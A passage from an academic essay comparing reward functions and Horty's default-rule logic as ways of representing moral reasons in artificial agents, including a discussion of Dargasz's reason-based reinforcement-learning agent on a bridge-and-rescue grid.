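Knoks and Slavkovik object that nothing in this system represents morality. The learned rewards mix the penalty for eating ghosts with rewards for dots and for winning, so a policy that maximises them isn't simply the most moral one. This seems right, though a designer could fix the problem by putting the penalty in a separate reward function. The sudden change between 0.215 and 0.22 suggests another worry, that whether the agent spares the ghosts depends on a setting somebody chose rather than on anything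 about ghosts.

### Several rewards in a fixed order

If a single total hides too much, the agent could receive a separate reward for each value. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) do this for an autonomous vehicle with the values of safety, comfort and achievement (the vehicle's own objective). The vehicle's behaviour depends on how they order the values.

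Knoks and Slavkovik explain that the order works like alphabetical order. The agent maximises the reward for the first value, and considers the second only when policies tie on the first. If we put people's welfare first and promises second, wading in earns (100, −5) and walking on earns (0, 5). The agent wades in because 100 is more than 0, and the −5 remains as a record of the broken promise.

Knoks and Slavkovik's main objection is that the relative importance of moral considerations changes with the situation, but the order is fixed. In Schroeder's example, someone misses a friend's wedding to help up a stranger who has fallen over. Helping might earn (2, −50) and going to the wedding (0, 50). If welfare comes first, the agent helps the stranger and misses the wedding. If promises come first, it gets to the wedding but walks past the drowning child in the other case, so neither order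 is right in both cases.

Simple addition does better here. Helping the stranger scores −48 and going to the wedding scores 50, while the drowning child still wins by 95 to 5. The fixed order keeps a record that is lost in the single total, but it doesn't allow the weighing that Ross thought was typical of duties.

An agent could have both if it received the rewards separately and combined them only to make its choice. Most work with several objectives combines them into a single number, according to Rodriguez-Soto (2026) in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*. The designer can also make each reward depend on the situation, so that keeping a promise earns nothing if somebody extracted it by threats. Knoks and Slavkovik's objection therefore seems strong against ranking values but much weaker against adding them. *Multiobjective MDPs with Conditional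 Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015) also describes a fixed order as too rigid, since such an order forbids taking a minimal risk for a large saving. It proposes making the order conditional. But then someone has to specify when promises come before welfare, which is much of what we wanted from a theory of weight.

Another approach leaves the comparison to people. In *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir note that one policy is rarely best for every value. They look for all the policies that no alternative beats on every value, and let the people in charge choose among them. This removes options that are worse on every value, but it wouldn't remove walking on to dinner, which is better than wading in for keeping promises.

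Knoks and Slavkovik's second objection is that achievement belongs to self-interest, not morality. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues never rank achievement first, but it can still rank above a moral value, in which case the agent will sometimes sacrifice that value to its own goal. Always ranking achievement last would prevent this, but an agent that puts every moral consideration ahead of its own task may never get much done.

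### What a single reward function can express

Even if we don't mind losing track of the promise, we may want to know whether any reward function would produce the right behaviour. Many researchers accept the *reward hypothesis* that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this by asking whether, for a given set of acceptable policies, any reward function makes exactly those policies optimal. They considered only *Markov* reward functions, in which the reward depends on the present step and not on earlier ones.

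They proved that for some sets of policies there is no such function. One of their examples has the same structure as this problem about fairness. A machine hands out two bottles of juice, one after the other. It may give Tommy and Annika one each, in either order, but may not give both to the same child. The states record only whether the machine is handing out the first or second bottle.

Let T1 and T2 be the rewards for giving Tommy the first and second bottles, and A1 and A2 the rewards for giving them to Annika. The fair policies earn T1 + A2 and A1 + T2, and the unfair ones earn T1 + T2 and A1 + A2. Each pair sums to T1 + T2 + A1 + A2, so no choice of rewards can make both fair policies earn more than both unfair ones.

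We can solve this problem by also recording in the state who got the first bottle, and then rewarding the machine for giving the second to the other child. We could also let the reward depend on the past. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) describes a task in which an agent earns rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for completing three subtasks, but only in the right order. Judging an act morally often requires this kind of memory, since whether going to dinner keeps a promise depends on what you said earlier.

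The theorem therefore shows that whether rewards can represent fairness depends on how the designer describes the situation. The problem also arises outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues randomly generated sets of acceptable policies for small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of these sets had no suitable reward function. They also found an efficient way to construct a reward function for a given set of policies or determine that none exists.

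Having several rewards helps here too. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of policies of this kind, some combination of rewards can characterise it. For the juice machine, one reward could count Tommy's bottles and another Annika's, and a policy would be acceptable if each count was at least one. Ranking the two rewards would not work, because the machine would give both bottles to the child whose reward ranked first.

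*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) reports a later result by Michael Bowling and colleagues that a single reward function can represent preferences if and only if they satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth axiom about timing. One of the four, continuity, requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

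Absolutists about killing may reject continuity because they think any chance of killing an innocent person, however small, is worse than any outcome in which nobody is killed. A large penalty doesn't capture this. If a killing has a reward of −1,000,000, a one-in-ten-million chance of it lowers the expected reward by only 0.1, which a benefit worth 1 outweighs. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that preferences like these need two rewards in a fixed order, with safety first. Such a ranking was too rigid for promises but suits rules that nothing can outweigh, although an agent that follows such a rule will give up any benefit to avoid the slightest extra risk.

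### Rewards without value-first

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains reward as the desirability or "goodness" of states and actions, which may suggest that a designer who uses a reward function puts value first. Abel and Ho argue instead that the number has no meaning by itself and only represents an order of preference. If we subtract 50 from both rewards in the drowning case, wading in earns 45 and walking on earns −45. The agent still prefers to wade in by the same margin, but on Knoks and Slavkovik's first reading, walking on has changed from "good" to "bad". So the sign of a reward shows whether an action is good only if the designer has also decided what zero means.

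Even if the designer's rewards do measure value, a buck-passer, or a consequentialist like Portmore, can still explain that value by reasons to want the child to live. With Abel and colleagues' procedure, the designer even starts with what is permitted and works out rewards to match, much as Ewing started with *ought*. This doesn't support an ought-first account either, because the order in which someone builds a system needn't be the order in which the facts explain each other.

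Designing an agent to maximise total reward commits the designer to something closer to teleology than to the value-first view. If the agent receives a fixed penalty for each killing it commits, it can kill one person now to avoid killing five later, the same choice that follows from relative value in Kamm's case. Value-first philosophers who reject promotion would object to that choice as firmly as Scanlon would.

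## Representing reasons in artificial agents with default rules

If an agent breaks a promise to save a child and receives only a total reward, it keeps no record of the broken promise. A designer can avoid this by giving the agent the reasons and a method for working out what they jointly support. The philosopher John Horty has developed such a method. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, point out that neither standard logic nor decision theory uses the concept of a reason, though people rely on it whenever they deliberate or justify their actions. They think a logic of reasons should explain how reasons interact, whatever reasons are and wherever they come from, just as ordinary logic relates propositions without explaining what a proposition is.

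### Rules with exceptions

Horty's logic uses *default rules*, which allow you to draw a conclusion unless something stands in the way. If you hear that Tweety is a bird, you can conclude by default that Tweety flies, but you should withdraw this when you learn that Tweety is a penguin. Horty (2012) bases a theory of reasons on such rules, in which a reason is the premise of a default rule. In the case of the drowning child, the theory needs three things:

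- The facts: a child is drowning, you have promised to go to dinner, and you can't both wade in and get to dinner.
- The default rules: a *promise rule* leads from your promise to going to dinner, and a *rescue rule* leads from the child's danger to wading in.
- The priority ordering: the rescue rule ranks above the promise rule.

Horty calls a set of rules that you might accept a *scenario*. Given the facts and a scenario, a rule is:

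- *triggered* if its premise follows from the facts together with the conclusions of the accepted rules;
- *conflicted* if the facts and the conclusions of the accepted rules imply that its conclusion is false;
- *defeated* if a higher-ranked rule is triggered, and that rule's conclusion and the facts imply that the lower-ranked rule's conclusion is false;
- *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

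A scenario is *proper* if it contains all the rules that are binding in it and no others. When there is only one proper scenario, you ought to do whatever follows from the facts and the conclusions of its rules.

Two rules give four scenarios to check. Both rules are triggered in all four, because the facts already include the promise and the danger. The promise rule is defeated in all four, because the rescue rule ranks above it and wading in would make you miss dinner.

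| Rules you accept | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Promise | Rescue | No |
| Promise only | Rescue | Promise | Neither | No |
| Rescue only | Promise | Promise | Rescue | Yes |
| Both | Both | Promise | Neither | No |

If you accept only the promise rule, you accept a defeated rule. If you accept both rules, their conclusions together contradict the facts. If you accept neither, you leave out the rescue rule, which is binding. Accepting the rescue rule alone is the only way to accept exactly the rules that are binding, so you ought to wade in.

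The promise rule is still triggered, so your promise is still a reason to go to dinner. An agent that stores these rules can therefore cite the promise when somebody asks why you owe your friend a phone call.

If neither rule ranked above the other, accepting the promise rule alone would also be a proper scenario. Horty has two accounts of such cases. On the conflict account, you ought to wade in and you ought to go to dinner, although you can't do both. On the disjunctive account, it follows only that you ought to do one or the other.

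What you ought to do can also go beyond what any single rule supports. In an example from Nair and Horty, you have promised to lend a friend $5 and to give $5 to charity. You have $15, and a film costs $7, so it seems that you ought not to see the film. Many philosophers think that whenever you ought to do something, you have a reason to do it, so they would need to derive a reason against seeing the film from your two promises. Horty thinks we don't need to derive one, because the conclusions of the two promise rules, together with the facts about your money, already imply that you won't see the film. A reasons-first philosopher can accept this, since your reasons still explain why you ought to skip the film, even if none of them is a reason to skip it.

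### Reasons about priority

In *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), default rules can also set the priorities among rules, so the rescue rule need not always rank above the promise rule. If it did, the logic would be open to the objection that Knoks and Slavkovik made to a fixed order of rewards.

Schroeder's wedding example shows how this could work. Suppose that the promise rule covers going anywhere you have promised to go, and that a *help rule* replaces the rescue rule and covers anyone who needs your help. We then add two rules about priority:

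- The *wedding rule*: if you have promised to attend a friend's wedding, the promise rule ranks above the help rule.
- The *emergency rule*: if lives depend on your help, the help rule ranks above the promise rule.

We also rank the emergency rule above the wedding rule. If a stranger falls over on your way to the wedding, the wedding rule is triggered and the emergency rule isn't. The promise rule therefore defeats the help rule, and you ought to go to the wedding. Suppose instead that there has been a mass shooting and you are the only emergency doctor available. Both priority rules are triggered and their conclusions conflict, so the higher-ranked emergency rule defeats the wedding rule. The help rule then defeats the promise rule, and you ought to treat the victims. The same rules imply that you should miss dinner to save the child, whereas neither fixed order of rewards was right about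 both the child and the wedding.

These rules don't settle whether to stop for a stranger when you are on your way to an ordinary meeting. Somebody has to add a rule for that, just as somebody had to specify when promises come before welfare in a conditional ranking of rewards. Horty's approach has the advantage that the agent can give a reason for each priority.

Reasons can also fail without being outweighed. Suppose Eric tells you that Tweety is a bird, and Rachael tells you that Eric can't tell birds from other things. Rachael hasn't given you a reason to think Tweety isn't a bird, but Eric's word is no longer a reason to think it is. Similarly, a promise extracted by a threat seems to give you no reason to keep it. Nair and Horty conclude that reasoning with reasons involves more than comparing weights. A defender of weights could reply that Rachael's remark reduces the weight of Eric's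 testimony to zero. But then we need an account of what changes the weights, which is part of what Horty's logic tries to provide.

Numerical weights work better than ranked default rules when small reasons add up. Suppose helping a stranger takes priority over keeping a promise to be on time for any one person, but thirty people are waiting for you. If the help rule ranks above each of the thirty promise rules, it defeats them all, however many there are. Nair and Horty include the accumulation of reasons among the topics that existing systems omit or treat inadequately. A designer could try to combine default rules with weights, and Knoks and Slavkovik cite a 2024 paper by Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit on estimating the weights of reasons.

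### An agent that learns from criticism

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining Horty's logic with reinforcement learning. Its example is a grid with a northern and a southern shore joined by a narrow bridge. An agent has to deliver a package to the southern shore as fast as possible. People wander around the grid and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out in time. If the agent steps onto an occupied square of the bridge, it pushes the person there into the water.

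The agent learns to deliver packages from rewards in the usual way. A separate part of the system, which starts with no rules, works out its duties. At each step:

1. The agent reads the morally relevant facts, such as that somebody is drowning, from labels attached to the current state.
2. It works out which duties it can't act on together, and adds this to the facts.
3. It finds the proper scenarios, and picks one at random if there are several.
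4. It excludes every action that doesn't fit the duties in that scenario, and chooses among the rest.
5. If it has neglected a duty, an adviser, called the moral judge, names the duty and the reason for it. The agent adds a rule that leads from this reason to this duty, unless it already has one, and ranks the rule above every rule in the scenario it picked.

The random choice in the third step follows the disjunctive account. (The definitions in the paper seem to give the two accounts the wrong way round, but this doesn't affect how the agent works.)

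Suppose the agent has learned to wait when somebody is on the bridge and to rescue anyone who is drowning, but hasn't learned which rule ranks higher. Somebody is drowning, and somebody else is blocking the bridge. The agent happens to pick the scenario that contains only the waiting rule, so it excludes moving south and stays put. The adviser objects that it should have rescued the person because they were drowning. The agent then ranks the rescue rule above the waiting rule, and next time it will cross the bridge without waiting.

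Baum and colleagues note that people naturally criticise each other this way, by saying what someone should have done and why, so the adviser needn't know anything about reward functions.

However, the proposal uses a fixed ordering of rules. Suppose the adviser later objects that the agent should have waited, because the swimmer was wearing a life jacket and the person on the bridge was frail. If the labels record only that somebody is in the water and somebody is on the bridge, the agent has to rank each rule above the other, which no ordering allows. The adviser's feedback is consistent, so this is not the problem of inconsistent feedback that Baum and colleagues leave for future work. The agent needs more detailed labels, or rules about priority like the ones in the wedding example.

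### What the tests showed

The 2024 paper didn't include any experiments. In her master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built such an agent and tested it on small versions of the grid. The agent treats the duty not to push people in as a constraint, which only removes some of its available actions. Rescuing someone is a goal, so when that duty is binding, a neural network trained for rescues takes control.

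The adviser in these tests was a program with fixed rules, not a person. Dargasz assumed that it didn't know how soon a swimmer would drown or how likely a collision was to push somebody in. It taught the agent to rank rescuing people above not pushing them. For comparison, Dargasz trained another agent on a single total reward, using a method from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues to make the moral rewards large enough. She ran each agent 1,000 times:

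| | Agent with rules | Agent trained on total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs with somebody in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed in | 44 | 0 |

The agent with rules did what the adviser had taught it. It found its duties in conflict in 44 runs, and all 44 pushes happened in those runs. The agent trained on total reward learned that it could let the person leave the bridge and still reach the swimmer in time. It also learned where somebody was going to fall in, and waited there. Part of the difference in rescues matters less, because the agent with rules had often delivered its package before anybody fell in. But if we judge only by results, the agent trained on total reward did better.

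Dargasz then made the outcomes uncertain and started every run with the two duties in conflict. When a collision had a 50 per cent chance of pushing the person in, and the swimmer had a 10 per cent chance of drowning at each step, the agent with rules rescued someone in 761 of 1,000 runs and pushed people in 456 times. When she raised the chance of drowning to 30 per cent, it made only 413 rescues and still pushed people in 450 times. It couldn't adjust, because its rules depend on whether somebody is in the water, not on whether a rescue is likely to succeed. Dargasz thinks one advantage of this is that a trivial change, such as from 10 to 11 per cent, can't reverse the agent's priorities. She accepts that a large change might be a good reason to reverse them.

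The ranking itself is also open to question. Most people who think that Ann must not kill one person to save two will doubt that the agent should risk pushing one person into the water to save another. Dargasz calls the ranking arguably sound, given how little the adviser knows. Perhaps it is, since the swimmer is already in danger and a collision might do no harm. But such an agent could have learned the opposite ranking just as easily, so the tests don't support either ranking over the other.

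The tests do show an advantage in keeping duties separate from the skills for carrying them out. After Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, the agent with rules kept going to the old place and made only 99 rescues in the 396 runs where somebody was in the water. She fixed this by training a new rescue network, without changing the rules or the other networks. The agent trained on total reward did worse, with 61 rescues in 791 such runs, and Dargasz had to recalculate the size of the moral rewards and retrain the whole agent.

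This separation also means that the agent and the adviser can agree on a duty but disagree about what fulfils it. The adviser's rules treated it as wrong to move on the bridge while somebody else was there. But a penalty for collisions had taught the agent to avoid pushing people, so it still stepped onto the bridge whenever it could avoid a collision. Repeating that somebody is on the bridge won't help, because the agent already has that rule.

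### Responding to a reason

We can still doubt that such an agent responds to moral reasons at all. Baum and colleagues distinguish actions supported by the reasons an agent *has* from those supported by the reasons there really are. The architecture aims to secure only the first kind of support. If the adviser taught the agent to push people in because they were on the bridge, the agent's "reasons" would support pushing them in the same way. Dargasz admits that we can't conclusively say which reasoning is sound without already knowing the ethical truth, and suggests that ethicists could help give the feedback. That might lead to better rules, but the agent would follow them in the same way as it would follow bad ones.

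People also learn from bad advisers, but someone who grew up with a cruel rule can come to see that it is cruel, for example by noticing how it affects people. Dargasz's agent can revise its rules only when the adviser objects. It also doesn't have to recognise that somebody is drowning, because the designer supplies that label. If the same label stood for a floating parcel, the agent would work out its duties in the same way, so it is hard to believe that it is responding to anything that makes drowning matter.

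On the right-reasons account of acting well, the agent does better than Alicia in one respect. Her careful cycling matched a moral reason only by coincidence, whereas the agent rescues somebody because the state has the label for drowning, and without that label it would carry on with its delivery. But nothing in the agent corresponds to caring about the person, and Dargasz grants that artificial agents lack motives in the human sense. If acting well requires concern for somebody, or even for doing what is right, the agent doesn't act well. It comes closer if what makes an act right only has to lead reliably to the act, at least as long as its labels are accurate.

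### From philosophy to design

Whether reasons or value comes first doesn't determine which of them an artificial agent should represent, because what explains a fact can differ from what a system stores. For example, many computers store a date as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, but that doesn't show that dates depend on that number.

A value-first philosopher could use Maguire's theory to calculate the weights of our reasons in many situations, and then give the agent default rules that match the results. A reasons-first philosopher could give the agent a reward of 100 for saving the child and 5 for keeping the promise, and say that these numbers represent the reasons' strength. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that we can explain why you ought to do something by mentioning a reason, without deciding why that fact is a reason. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both accept a rule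 that leads from the child's danger to wading in. To explain why the danger is a reason, the utilitarian will mention the bad consequences of leaving the child, and the Kantian will mention the child's dignity.

Dargasz draws the stronger conclusion that designers who use reasons can avoid committing themselves to a moral theory. The logic alone does not commit them to one, but any complete set of rules excludes some theories. For example, her agent's ranking of the two duties is incompatible with an absolute duty not to push innocent people into the water.

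The choice between rules and rewards still matters in practice, partly because an agent may have to justify itself to the people it affects. An agent with rules can accurately report that it missed dinner because a child was drowning, since its rule about drowning children determined what it did. An agent trained only on a total reward can't give such a report. Neither agent can explain why drowning is bad unless somebody has added that explanation.

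Agents that follow rules and agents trained on rewards also handle conflicts and new cases differently. With rules, we can see which duty takes priority and correct the ranking directly, but rewards make it easier to account for probabilities and for small reasons that add up. Either kind of agent may ignore a danger that nobody thought of. An adviser can add a missing rule with one remark, though the agent may still have to learn how to act on it. Changing a total reward usually means retraining the whole agent.

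Rules also make it easier to check whether the agent did the right thing for the right reason. The agent that waited where somebody was about to fall in was rewarded for pulling people out, so it had no incentive to stop them from falling in, however considerate it looked. The grid gave it no way to warn people, and we can't tell from the number of rescues whether it would have. With an agent that uses rules, we can at least look up which fact led it to act, although Dargasz's rescue network also learned from rewards.

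The dispute about what comes first can still affect design indirectly, when the two sides disagree about cases. Suppose a designer accepts Maguire's theory and derives every rule from the value of what an act would promote. Her agent would apparently have no reason to keep a pointless promise, and Kiesewetter would say it should have one. She has to decide whether the agent should keep such promises, and if she decides it should, she can add a promise rule without first settling whether keeping promises is good because there is reason to do it, or the other way around.
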